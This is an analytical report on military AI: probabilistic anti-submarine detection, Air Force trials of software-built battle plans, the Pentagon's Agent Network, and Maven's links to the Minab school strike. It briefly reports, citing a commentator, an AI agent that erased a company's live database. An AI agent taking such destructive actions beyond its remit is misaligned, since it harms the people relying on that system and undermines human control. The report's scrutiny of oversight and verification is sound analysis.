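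The contact now goes to the Navy's Remote Operations Centre, where analysts can listen to the recording, compare it with known shipping and ask for a reading from another sensor. The hum has only a 17% chance of being a submarine, but they would be wrong to discard it. If a second, independent reading is also 20 times more likely with a submarine present than without one, the odds of a submarine rise to 400 to 99, a probability of about 80%.

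The commander ashore then decides whether to send an aircraft or a frigate, based on what else those crews could be doing and what the submarine might be near. An aircraft crew would drop sonobuoys to locate the contact and decide whether it is a submarine. In peacetime they could follow it but not attack, since Russian submarines may lawfully cross the open ocean. In a war someone would also have to authorise an attack, and the public plans for Atlantic Net don't specify who.

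The estimate rises from 17% to 80% only if the two readings are independent, as with the second sensor in the rocket-launcher example. They aren't independent if the hum comes from a trawler's winch and two hydrophones of the same type feed the same classifier. The second reading should raise the estimate only to the extent that a submarine is more likely to produce it than another source *that has already produced the first reading*.

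For example, a submarine that triggers the first sensor might trigger the second 80% of the time. If only 4% of the noises that falsely trigger the first sensor also trigger the second, the second reading multiplies the odds that a submarine is present by 20. If half of them do, it multiplies the odds by 1.6, and the probability rises from 17% to 24%. If 80% of them do, the second reading leaves the probability unchanged, even though the display shows two detections.

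An enemy can cause the same error on purpose. Kaushal and Black suggest that cheap uncrewed craft could imitate the sound of more valuable vessels to mislead Russia, and Russia could do the same to Atlantic Net. An active sonar echo might reveal that such a decoy is far too small to be a submarine.

### What an empty search is worth

Most searches find nothing, but an empty search still lowers the probability that the submarine is in the area searched. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a submarine is in area A, and a sensor that would detect it there 70% of the time searches the area and finds nothing. Before the search, there was a 12% chance that the submarine was in A and would be missed (40% × 30%), and a 60% chance that it was elsewhere. The probability that it is in A is now 12 / (12 + 60), or about 17%.

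If *p* is the chance that the submarine is in an area and *d* is the chance that a search detects it if it is there, a search that finds nothing lowers *p* to *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). The probability that the searched area loses moves to the other areas. In the table, the submarine is known to be in one of three areas and does not move, and each search has a 70% chance of finding it if it is in the area searched.

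| Area | At the start | After an empty search of A | Then of B | Then of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 17% | 26% | 40% |
| B | 36% | 50% | 23% | 36% |
| C | 24% | 33% | 51% | 24% |

After three searches find nothing, the percentages are back where they started. The searches are still useful if the staff were unsure whether a submarine was present. If they initially put that probability at 50%, the three searches would lower it to 23%.

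The weak point is the 70% detection rate, which water conditions can change. If a temperature layer has cut the rate in A to 35%, an empty search leaves a 30% chance that the submarine is there, and staff who still assume 70% will put the chance at 17% and move on too early. Searching again helps only if the second search could detect a submarine that the first missed, and a hydrophone that stays above the layer may miss the same submarine every time.

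The most probable area isn't always the best one to search first. If a layer reduces the detection rate in A to 30%, a search there has a 12% chance of success. A search in C, where the detection rate is 70%, has a 17% chance even though the submarine is less likely to be there. The temperature readings from gliders can therefore change where a commander sends an aircraft, even if the gliders never hear a submarine.

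### Instructions given before launch

An hour after a detection, a submarine travelling at 15 knots could be anywhere within a circle of about 700 square nautical miles. After eight hours, the circle covers about 45,000 square nautical miles. A glider that reports every eight hours may therefore detect a submarine correctly but give a search aircraft little help in finding it.

If the glider surfaced whenever its software detected something promising, and each report interrupted listening for an hour, 12 false alarms a day would use up half its time. Kaushal and Black discuss processing data on the vehicle so that it has less to send. This makes reports faster, but the software discards most of the sound before an analyst can check it.

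Much of the commander's judgement therefore has to go into instructions before launch. Someone must choose the patrol area and depth, the alert threshold, and when the vehicle should surface, and decide whether it may use active sonar and what it should do if it loses contact. These choices let the commander control what the vehicle does, but only in conditions they foresaw.

If a fishing fleet moved into the area the next day, an analyst with a live connection would notice the extra false alarms and adjust the detection threshold, but a submerged glider would keep following its old instructions until it next made contact. Silence is also ambiguous, because a glider sends no reports if it has heard nothing or if it has sunk. If the staff treat a lost glider's silence as a search that found nothing, they will lower their estimate of the probability of a submarine in an area where one may have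 passed.

How much control people have over uncrewed sensors depends on the equipment. An uncrewed surface boat can keep a satellite link while it listens, so people ashore can redirect it. Seabed sensors can send data continuously by cable, though Kaushal and Black expect Russia to attack the existing seabed network as a conflict approaches. Submerged vehicles are the hardest to control. If a vehicle only listens, poor communication mostly causes delays and lost information, because people still decide what to do about a contact.

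An armed vehicle is different. In September 2026 Excalibur, a British uncrewed submarine, fired an American Mk 48 torpedo in a trial, as Trevithick (2026) reported in *Torpedo Fired From Uncrewed Submarine For The First Time By U.S., U.K*. The government's description of the planned Type 93, in *UK drone transformation to strengthen armed forces*, is that it will help crewed submarines "seek and destroy" enemy ones. If such a vehicle had to ask permission before firing, the target might escape while it waited for a reply. If a commander gave permission in advance, for a set area and period, they might be unable to withdraw it when a friendly submarine entered the area or a ceasefire began. Of the ways a person can intervene in a strike, stopping it is the one that a lost connection removes completely. (How US policy would classify such a vehicle is a separate question.)

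### Whether a warning is enough

Kaushal and Black think the network could work and still fail to deter Russia. They expect Russia to send its quietest submarines into the Atlantic before a war starts, when NATO can detect them but not attack. The submarines would then try to lose their pursuers further out, in places such as the Sargasso Sea, where mixing currents make tracking difficult. Meanwhile, American ships would be drawn away from the Norwegian Sea to protect the US coast.

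Kaushal and Black's evidence includes a Soviet exercise called Atrina, in which five submarines went under the ice around Greenland and headed for Bermuda. Americans considered it a failure because they had detected the submarines. The Soviets considered it a success partly because so many Allied ships and aircraft had been busy following them. The exercise shows that a navy may accept detection if the mission achieves other aims, but one Cold War exercise can't show what Russia would do now. Kaushal and Black also rely on recent deployments near the United States and on Russian military writing.

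Kaushal and Black warn that a barrier of cheap, slow sensors in the Norwegian Sea would be a "maritime Maginot Line", which Russia would go around. Even Orca, a very large American underwater vehicle, reaches only about 8 knots. Uncrewed surface ships can go faster, but the first large one for the US Navy is likely to cost $497 million, compared with $434 million for a crewed surveillance ship. Kaushal and Black would put cheap sensors further east, at the polar front, and build larger uncrewed ships that could help frigates follow submarines into the Atlantic. They support the basic idea of Atlantic Bastion and describe their proposal as a refinement of it.

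Salisbury worries more about the network's survival. SOSUS probably lasted because it was secret, whereas Russia can guess where much of Atlantic Bastion's equipment will be and would probably attack it early in a war. Salisbury still thinks Britain should accept the risk, provided the network has spare capacity and there is a plan for replacing losses.

The Navy's defenders make a good case that drones don't need to chase submarines, which critics say they can't do. Captain Chris Hill, who directs the project, says autonomous systems are meant "to augment, not replace, crewed platforms", UK Defence Journal reported. Carns told Parliament that eight Type 26 frigates are enough and that uncrewed systems should extend the area the frigates cover, according to Parallel Parliament's *North Atlantic Submarine Activity Debate* (2026). The retired commodore Steve Prest told Forces News that Atlantic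 Net will make Russian submarines much more likely to be detected and tracked.

Prest's case is stronger on detection than on tracking. An acoustic network that operates all year could spare frigates from patrolling empty water, but it can't supply the ships and aircraft needed to track what it detects. UK Defence Journal reported that experts made the same point to MPs. False alarms would also occupy those ships and aircraft. If the RAF sent one of its nine Poseidons after every contact with a 17% chance of being a submarine, about five flights in six would be chasing something other than a submarine. At 80%, it would be one in five.

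## The US Air Force trials of machine-made battle plans

Once a commander decides to act on a target, staff must work out which aircraft will go, what weapons they will carry, where they will refuel and what will protect them. In 2025 the US Air Force ran three trials in which software did part of this planning. The software produced options far faster than people, and in the third trial the best tool also made far fewer errors. Nearly all the public evidence comes from Air Force press releases and interviews with the officers in charge, who had an incentive to present the results favorably.

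### What the trials tested

The Air Force calls the trials DASH, for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. A test unit, the 805th Combat Training Squadron, hosted them in Las Vegas. In each trial, several software companies and a team of military programmers built tools for one narrow function. Serving battle managers, who direct aircraft during an operation, then tested the tools.

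*Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, written by Henley for the Air Force's public affairs staff, defines three functions that together produce a course of action. If the target is an enemy radar, the first function lists the actions available against it, such as bombing or jamming. The second ranks the aircraft, weapons or jammers that could carry out each action. The third adds whatever support the top-ranked choice needs, such as a tanker, an escort and a drone to photograph the result, and then does the same for the next choice on the list.

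The trial in summer 2025 tested tools for listing actions. American and Canadian crews took part, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. Breaking Defense reported in *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* that the tools made the crews' decisions seven times faster. DASH 2 covered matching weapons to targets, and DASH 3 covered full courses of action.

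### How software builds a plan

A staff with four targets might choose from six aircraft, three weapons, four routes and ten take-off times for each. That makes 720 combinations per target and about 270 billion for all four. To avoid trying them all, a search program first discards the impossible ones, such as a missile that doesn't fit the aircraft or a route longer than the fuel allows. Then it builds the plan one target at a time. If sending the only free tanker to the first target puts the third out of reach, the program goes back and makes a different choice. It also abandons any partial plan whose best possible completion would score worse than a complete plan it has already found. This last method, known as branch and bound, can eliminate billions of combinations at once without losing the best one.

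The result depends on how the program scores a plan. Suppose destroying the radar is worth 10 points. A bomber on the direct route has an 80% chance of destroying it and a 10% chance of being shot down. A detour cuts the risk to the bomber to 2%, but the longer flight gives the radar crew time to move, so the chance of success falls to 70%. If a bomber is worth *b* points, the direct route scores 8 − 0.10*b* and the detour scores 7 − 0.02*b*. The scores are equal when *b* is 12.5, so the program ranks the direct route first if a staff officer enters 10 and the detour first if the officer enters 15. A commander who sees only the ranked list may not know that the order depends on a value someone chose.

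A language model can draft a plan from an instruction that nobody has turned into a formula, such as "avoid embarrassing the host nation". But it predicts likely text, which doesn't in itself involve calculating fuel use, so it can produce a well-written plan that sends an aircraft beyond its range. A search program given correct data and a fuel rule can't make that mistake.

Developers can combine a language model, which translates the commander's request into constraints, with a search program, which looks for plans that satisfy them. The translation is then the weak point. If the model turns "after dark" into 18:00 and the sun sets at 19:40, the search will produce plans that meet the wrong time constraint. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme behind the 2025 trials, told Warrior Maven that they included language models (*air force ai shortens targeting attack from 10 minutes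 to 10 seconds*). The Air Force has not said what method the most successful tool used.

### DASH 2 and the unworkable plans

Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the same programme, gave the best-known figures from DASH 2. Staff using their usual methods produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates this as a 400-fold difference in speed. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, adds that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

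It also puts the software's output at 30 times that of the human teams, which is hard to reconcile with the other numbers. If 6,000 solutions are 30 times the human total, the teams produced about 200. At three plans every 16 minutes, that would take one crew nearly 18 hours. Several crews may have worked at once, or a "solution" may be much smaller than a plan, such as one weapon paired with one target. The software was clearly much faster, but none of the multiples deserves much weight.

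Two accounts of the plans' quality also seem to conflict, but they can both be true. Henley writes that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance", while General Claude told reporters that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In a statement quoted by DefenseScoop, the Air Force described the software's error rates as "commensurate with human error", and human error may have been considerable. Fewer than half the human plans in DASH 3 were workable, though the task was harder. In DASH 2, one company's recommendations were valid only about 70% of the time.

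At the same error rate, faster planning also produces more bad plans. A crew that writes 11 plans an hour and gets 30% of them wrong produces about three bad plans an hour. Software working at the rate General Claude described would produce 4,500 plans an hour, including 1,350 bad ones.

The errors were also subtle. They resembled a failure to allow for the right sensor in particular weather, which an officer can catch only by knowing the sensor. Claude blamed the two-week development period, which left no time to build in every factor and check. That explanation is plausible because a single change to the algorithm would have raised the 70% tool above 90%. This would have removed at least two-thirds of its errors, so most of them probably had one cause.

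### DASH 3 and the 97% score

British crews joined the Americans and Canadians for DASH 3 in September 2025. The problems ranged from planning an air strike to protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were "viable and tactically valid". Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software took under a minute and the best tool scored 97%.

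This compares the best of several tools with people in general, and picking the top scorer somewhat overstates how good it is. If seven tools each had a true success rate of 85%, and judges scored 30 plans from each, the top score would average about 93% by luck. Luck can't explain a 49-point gap, but the winning tool might well score lower in a second test.

The test conditions explain more of the gap. Ohlund described them in an interview with Breaking Defense, *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the crews' normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software had the same 20 or so pages of background documents, including tables of missile and jammer performance, but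 the people often forgot or misremembered them. The company behind the tool that scored 97% had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use, so the score reflects a good deal of human preparation.

The simulation also could not fully include weather, so organisers announced airfield closures and delays by hand. The example General Claude gave of a subtle error in DASH 2 involved weather, and the higher score in DASH 3 doesn't show that developers had solved that problem.

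The biggest gap in the evidence is how the plans were scored. The Air Force has not published the criteria for a viable plan, the number of plans the judges scored or the results for the other tools. If the judges mainly checked limits on fuel, range and timing, a search program should score close to 100%, because it discards plans that break those limits. A high score would be more impressive if the judges also considered how the enemy might respond.

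The trial is reasonable evidence that software with well-prepared data can beat hurried people on unfamiliar problems, which staffs do face in war, but weak evidence about how it compares with experienced planners doing work they know. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. If crews will use the tools that way, the most useful figure would be the viability of plans after people edit them, which the Air Force has not released.

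### The 2026 rounds

In May 2026 the Air Force chained the three functions together, using a different company's tool for each. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said the team could now do five or six jobs in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. Some of that improvement may have come from a week's practice. Ohlund said the data analysis was still under way, DefenseScoop reported in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*.

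Chaining tools makes errors accumulate. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time, and a good plan needs all three to be right, only 73% of plans will be good. If each tool is right 97% of the time, 91% of plans will be good. These percentages apply if the errors are independent and no later tool or person corrects an earlier mistake.

Another DASH round followed in July, with scenarios that included changes to the rules of engagement while crews were working. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes software that let crews and companies compare runs with and without the new tools in real time, but gives no viability figures. The programme is moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Trials of this kind will be harder to score, because judges can look up whether a tanker has enough fuel but may reasonably disagree about whether a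 risk was worth taking.

### Who checks 6,000 plans

Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the test unit, told SIGNAL Media that a human will always make the final decision and that the number of available decisions is growing ever faster. Those statements are hard to reconcile. If 70% of 6,000 plans are valid, 1,800 are invalid. Reviewing all 6,000 for one minute each would take 100 hours, so 100 people would have to work without a break to keep up with one tool.

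Nobody needs 6,000 plans, of course. They amount to 300 for each of 20 problems, and many are probably near-copies with a take-off time five minutes later. A staff might want three distinct plans per problem, or 60 in all. But a minute is too short to find a subtle error. At ten minutes each, 60 plans take ten hours to review, and the crews in DASH 2 could have written that many themselves in a little over five. Machine plans save staff time only if checking one takes less than the five minutes or so a person needs to write one. (The limit is higher if the staff would also have checked the human plans.)

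Showing only the highest-scoring plans can make matters worse. A plan that leaves out a necessary escort needs fewer aircraft and less fuel, so it may outscore every sound plan. If 30% of the plans contain that mistake, the top three could all be bad.

A separate program that checked every plan against fixed rules would help more. It would test, for example, whether the fuel lasts, whether the weapon fits the aircraft and whether two missions need the same tanker at once. Suppose it catches 90% of the bad plans and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. It would pass 3,990 good plans and 180 bad ones, so about 4% of the plans it passed would be bad. If most of the errors come from a factor that its programmers also forgot, it might catch only a third of the bad plans, and 23% of the plans it passed would be bad. As with a second sensor, the checker has to make different mistakes from the tool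 it checks, so a different team should write it, preferably with its own source of data.

Reviewing a random sample of plans can reveal flaws that the rules miss. If a flaw affects a fifth of the plans, a reviewer who examines 20 at random has a 99% chance of seeing it. The developers can then correct the cause and run the search again, which takes seconds. If a flaw affects only 1% of plans, the chance of seeing it in a sample of 20 falls to 18%. People would still need to review the few plans that reach the commander, and they could spend much longer than a minute on each.

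### The 72-hour air tasking cycle

The DASH problems took minutes, whereas planning a day of air strikes takes three days. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco divide the three-day cycle into stages and suggest what software could do in each. Choosing weapons and allocating aircraft together take up one 30-hour block.

| Stage | Hours before flying starts | What the staff produces | Possible use of software |
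|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 72–60 | The commander's directive for air operations | Outside their study |
| Target development | 60–36 | A ranked target list | Keeping one current list for every headquarters |
| Choosing weapons | 48–18 | A weapon and aircraft type for each target | Gathering information for human planners |
| Allocation | 48–18 | A master plan of aircraft, tankers and times | Scheduling automatically |
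| Writing orders | 18–12 | Orders with call signs, frequencies and refuelling details | Drafting automatically |

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that software could speed up steps that now take 60 of the 72 hours. The stages from target development to writing orders add up to 60 hours, but they overlap, so they take 48 hours from start to finish. Even if they took no time at all, 24 hours would remain, with 12 for the commander's guidance and 12 between issuing the orders and the start of flying.

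A day's air plan also differs from a DASH problem because it covers hundreds of targets, and the missions compete for the same tankers and escorts. Plans that would each work alone may therefore fail when combined. If a staff plans 200 missions and 3% are unworkable, it has to repair six, and each repair may take an aircraft from another mission.

Software may be most valuable for late changes. Adding one target after the list closes can mean moving a bomber, then its tanker, then the other aircraft that needed the tanker. A program can quickly trace all these effects, which people can rarely do in time. It can also mark the changes so that reviewers check only the altered missions, say 12 out of 200. Developers would need to make the program prefer small changes, or it might rearrange 150 missions to save a little fuel.

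Planning software cannot work without data on friendly forces. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of a target that requires four long-range missiles. A squadron has two F-35s that can carry two each, and two pilots are free. If the software has no record of whether those pilots are qualified to use the missile, someone has to ask the squadron. Parcel companies can schedule automatically because they record the state of every vehicle and warehouse in one place. The Air Force keeps much of its equivalent information in its squadrons, and the people who hold it worry that others will misread it or find mistakes in it. A Pentagon review identified the same problem 20 years ago. In January 2026 the Secretary of Defense ordered the services to maintain catalogues of their data and open up access to it, which is a start. The winning company in DASH 3 solved its data problem by cleaning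 about 20 pages. An air operations centre would have to clean the data for every squadron and keep it up to date during a war.

### Ammunition resupply

Ammunition resupply is a more modest application and probably a better place to start. Faster targeting has made resupply more urgent, since artillery units that fire sooner run out sooner. The Army forecasts how much ammunition each unit will need, collects reports of the unit's stocks, places an order and plans the deliveries. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose adding all four steps to the Maven Smart System, which already holds the target lists needed for the forecast. The system could then continuously update a draft order for a commander to approve.

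The stock reports are the weakest part of the system, because they have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. If a battery reports 400 shells and then fires 60 an hour, it will have 100 left after five hours. Software that reads the five-hour-old report as current will calculate that the battery can keep firing for more than six and a half hours, but it will run out in an hour and 40 minutes. A better routing algorithm would not correct this error, so the software could still send trucks to the wrong battery.

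An unnecessary delivery is usually easier to correct than a mistaken strike, although it can still leave another battery without shells while it is under attack. The time saved could also go into examining alternative plans. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's savings are estimates, though, because the air planning and resupply systems they describe don't yet exist.

### Agents that also choose the problem

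In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents (programs that carry out a series of tasks with limited supervision). The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds", according to *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, published by the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). They build on the Maven software, which already lets users compare ways of striking a target by constraints such as time to strike, as CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes. The department says the network does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders make every decision. It has promised rigorous testing but gave no results at the launch.

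In the DASH trials, people set the problem and the software looked for solutions. Agent Network's software also searches incoming reports for developments that require a decision. A commander can reject a poor option, but can't easily notice when the agents pass over an important report and so offer no options. To catch such omissions, reviewers would have to sample the discarded reports as well as the plans.

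Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* reports several other concerns. Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, uses a theorem in computer science to argue that some tasks need more computation than a language model performs for each word or part of a word it generates, so the model is bound to get them wrong. But a model can generate more text while working on a harder problem, and an agent can hand the fuel and routing calculations to a search program, so the limit is less serious than it sounds. Sikka's argument is a good reason to design the agents that way, but the Pentagon has not said whether it did.

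The practical worries are more serious. Illia Pashkov, who edits a publication about AI agents, is enthusiastic about their speed but points to a company whose agent erased a live database. He warns that agents can't tell when they are going wrong unless developers build them carefully. An intelligence security official at the Pentagon, who does not work on Agent Network, said that many Pentagon offices are starting to deploy agents and that governing them all will be nearly impossible. If one agent summarises a report, another picks the target and a third drafts the options, investigators will need a record of every step to find where an error began.

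Staffing may matter as much as software design. Jensen concludes in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* that smaller staffs working with agents produce better options faster than large traditional headquarters, but still need people who can verify the recommendations and take over if the network fails. The Pentagon's AI office, which leads Agent Network, paid for that study. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect pressure to cut the number of people involved in decisions and the time they take once commanders see how fast the tools are. Cutting planners would proportionally reduce the number of plans a headquarters can check in an hour.

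## The Maven Smart System and the strike on a school in Minab

The data company Palantir makes the Maven Smart System, the software on which the Pentagon built Agent Network. Maven helped US forces strike about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. On the first morning of the war, a missile, almost certainly American, hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

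Anonymous US officials have blamed a database entry that still described the school as a military building, about ten years after a fence separated it from a naval base. Others say commanders bypassed warnings that the data were old. The Pentagon has not released its investigation, so it is still unclear whether Maven contributed to the error.

### What Maven does in a headquarters

Maven combines about 179 data feeds, according to *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). The feeds include satellite and drone pictures, radar signals and intercepted communications. Maven places them on one shared map, so an officer who clicks on a location can see what different sources have recorded there. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said commanders previously had to consult eight or nine separate systems (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

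Suppose a satellite photographs a missile launcher parked beside a road. The headquarters might handle it like this:

1. Image-recognition software marks the vehicle and labels it a launcher.
2. An analyst compares the picture with other sources, such as radar, and nominates the launcher as a target.
3. Maven ranks it against other targets and suggests a unit, a weapon and a direction of attack.
4. Legal advisers review the target, and a commander approves or refuses the strike.
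5. After the strike, Maven helps assess the damage and updates the target list.

The location and description of a fixed site, such as a naval base, usually come from a military database, and planners may have selected the site years earlier. Defense One (2026) describes Maven cross-referencing such databases with public information to generate targets. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the Pentagon uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, so image recognition may play no part in targeting fixed sites. The school in Minab was on a list of fixed sites.

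Accounts differ on what language models do in Maven. Anthropic's model Claude was added to the system in late 2024, and Klare writes that commanders can use the two together to list targets by type and rank them. Albergotti describes a narrower use, scanning and summarising documents. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* makes the strongest claim, that Maven and Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

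That figure may confuse targets suggested with targets struck, because Manson gives 1,000 as the number that US forces hit. Manson also says language models speed up decisions but don't find targets in images. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) likewise disputes a published description of Claude's role. Some of the disagreement may be about words, since a model that retrieves and sorts existing database entries could be said to "suggest" them. (The Pentagon has since moved to replace Claude, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on its use.)

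### From drone video to 100,000 users

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone video for objects. In one case, five people watched a screen all day and still missed a lot. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first led the project, wanted a broader system, with a digital map on which an officer could click a white dot and get the coordinates for a strike. Google, an early contractor, did not renew its contract. According to an essay reposted by the Dutch campaign group Palestina Komitee, Palantir took over in 2019, and the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps began testing the system in exercises.

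The corps used Maven in a real war in 2022, when it sent people to Europe to help Ukraine find Russian targets. Bateman and Manson describe algorithms that performed poorly at first because developers hadn't adapted them to snow, tanks or Ukrainian terrain. The team gathered more satellite pictures and had companies retrain the software overnight, partly on pictures of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. The software then began to find useful objects, and the Americans passed the locations to the Ukrainians, who sometimes acted within seconds.

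Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, linked the increase to the war with Iran. In March the deputy defence secretary ordered the services to make Maven a program of record, which gives it a regular place in the budget. The Pentagon had already raised the contract ceiling above $1 billion.

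These numbers show strong demand, but they don't measure how well the software works. They also don't mean that 100,000 people choose targets. The Pentagon is extending Maven to the National Guard Bureau, for example, and many users may need only the map or the supply data.

### Whether 20 people can do the work of 2,000

Maven's supporters often say it lets 20 people do the work of 2,000. The comparison became widely known through a 2024 study of the XVIII Airborne Corps by Emelia Probasco, who co-wrote *Beyond Targeting*. The study compares a targeting cell of about 20 people in the corps's recent exercises with the roughly 2,000 staff who did targeting during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

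The two groups worked nearly 20 years apart, and only one was fighting a war. Satellites and communications also improved in between, so Maven can't account for the whole difference. An exercise doesn't show how many targets the staff would have got wrong against a real enemy.

The biggest problem is deciding whom to count. A cell of 20 can work quickly if other people have already collected the intelligence, and Albergotti writes that thousands of people gather intelligence and analyse satellite photos to build US target lists. If the cell depends on 500 analysts elsewhere, and the Iraq figure of 2,000 already includes everyone who did that work, the comparison is between 520 people and 2,000. The reduction in staff then falls from a factor of 100 to about four.

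That would still be a large saving. A fairer test would assign the same targets to one staff with Maven and one without, count everyone who contributed, and score mistakes as well as speed.

### The published accuracy figures

According to the best-known figures, reported by Air Force Times, Maven's image recognition identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. The figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, so they were about two years old when the war with Iran began. Developers may have improved the software a good deal since 2024, as they did overnight in Ukraine.

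Even with a current figure of 60%, a commander could not work out what share of alerts are correct, because that also depends on the base rate and on the false-alarm rate, which the published figures don't include.

The software's own confidence score may not help either. Air Force Times also describes an experimental Air Force targeting program that in 2021 was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence. That program was not Maven, but Maven users also need to know whether a displayed confidence score matches actual accuracy.

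Nobody has reported that image recognition picked out the school in Minab. Better recognition of tanks and launchers would probably not have prevented the strike.

### A school on part of an old naval base

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood on the same block as buildings of the Revolutionary Guard's navy, on a site that had once been part of the navy's base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite pictures that a fence went up between 2013 and 2016, separating the building from the base. The watchtowers near the building were removed, three public entrances opened, and a sports field was painted on the asphalt.

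Other investigators found much the same. The Washington Post's analysis, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), dates the wall to 2015 and identifies a play area visible on Google Earth from 2017. Human Rights Watch (2026) reviewed about 40 satellite images covering 25 years. The school also had a website, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. This is the best-documented part of the case because anyone can check the images.

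The military's records were out of date. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains a database of thousands of possible targets and assigns each one a number and an agency responsible for updating it. One person familiar with the process told the Post that responsibility for the Minab entry probably lay with either the DIA or the intelligence staff of Central Command, the headquarters running the war. The New York Times reported that the DIA had paid more attention to Iran's missiles than to its navy.

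At least one analyst had noticed the change. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, the analyst flagged it in 2019 in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing faults in 2020. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, cites a US official who gave a similar account of the analyst and said the discovery never became widely known among the staffs and agencies involved.

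It is less clear what the military thought the building was. The DIA's code marked it as a military target, according to The New York Times. One of the Post's sources said the military had identified it as a factory. Another mentioned an arms depot in the same area and did not know whether planners had confused the two.

The age of the images doesn't fully explain the mistake. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the images were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. By then the fence, the separate entrances and the play area had been there for at least two years. If that report is right, someone either didn't look closely at the images or looked and still accepted the military label.

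### The warnings, the approval and the strike

CNN reported in July that the Pentagon's target-development software contained automatic alerts that intelligence on some Iranian targets was years out of date. Common Dreams, summarising that report, quotes the message that the targets "needed to be re-vetted". A senior officer had to approve each addition to a strike list, according to Harici. Cohen writes in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that commanders bypassed the alerts and approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", to have targets ready at the start of the war.

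All of this comes from anonymous sources. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) places the alerts inside the "target-development platform", which may or may not be Maven.

The commander who approves a target is usually a three-star officer. Albergotti adds that reviewers look at the target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems wrong, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. A separate check of the underlying intelligence, called target vetting, is optional. It is not publicly known who approved the Minab target, or whether anyone ordered the vetting or the image comparison. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

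The strike came on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40, and teachers in Minab phoned parents to ask them to collect their children. At 10:15, state media announced the closure of all schools. Children were still waiting to go home when the strike hit, but its exact time is uncertain. The provincial governor put it at around 10:45, while one father told the Post he reached the school at about 11:20 and was waiting outside when the first explosion came.

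The Associated Press found damage to at least five buildings in the compound. A video that The New York Times verified shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base beside the school. The United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks. However, the video doesn't show a missile hitting the school, and nobody outside the military has established how many missiles hit it.

### How many people died

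Iranian officials and state media gave most of the early toll figures, and Iran restricted independent reporting. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) gave a toll of at least 165 in March. A CNN report that KSL carried that month, *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, used a higher figure from state media. In July, Radio Royal reported a lower figure from Iranian officials.

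| Date in 2026 | Who gave the figure | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Hospital doctors, through a Minab resident who spoke to the Associated Press | At least 108 bodies, probably an undercount |
| 1 March | Iranian state media | About 150 |
| 11 March | Bowman and colleagues | At least 165 |
| 11 March | Iranian officials, in The New York Times | At least 175, most of them children |
| March | Iranian state media, in KSL | 168 children and 14 teachers |
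| July | Iranian officials, in Radio Royal | At least 156 |
| July | Airwars, in the Associated Press reconstruction | 157 to 168 |

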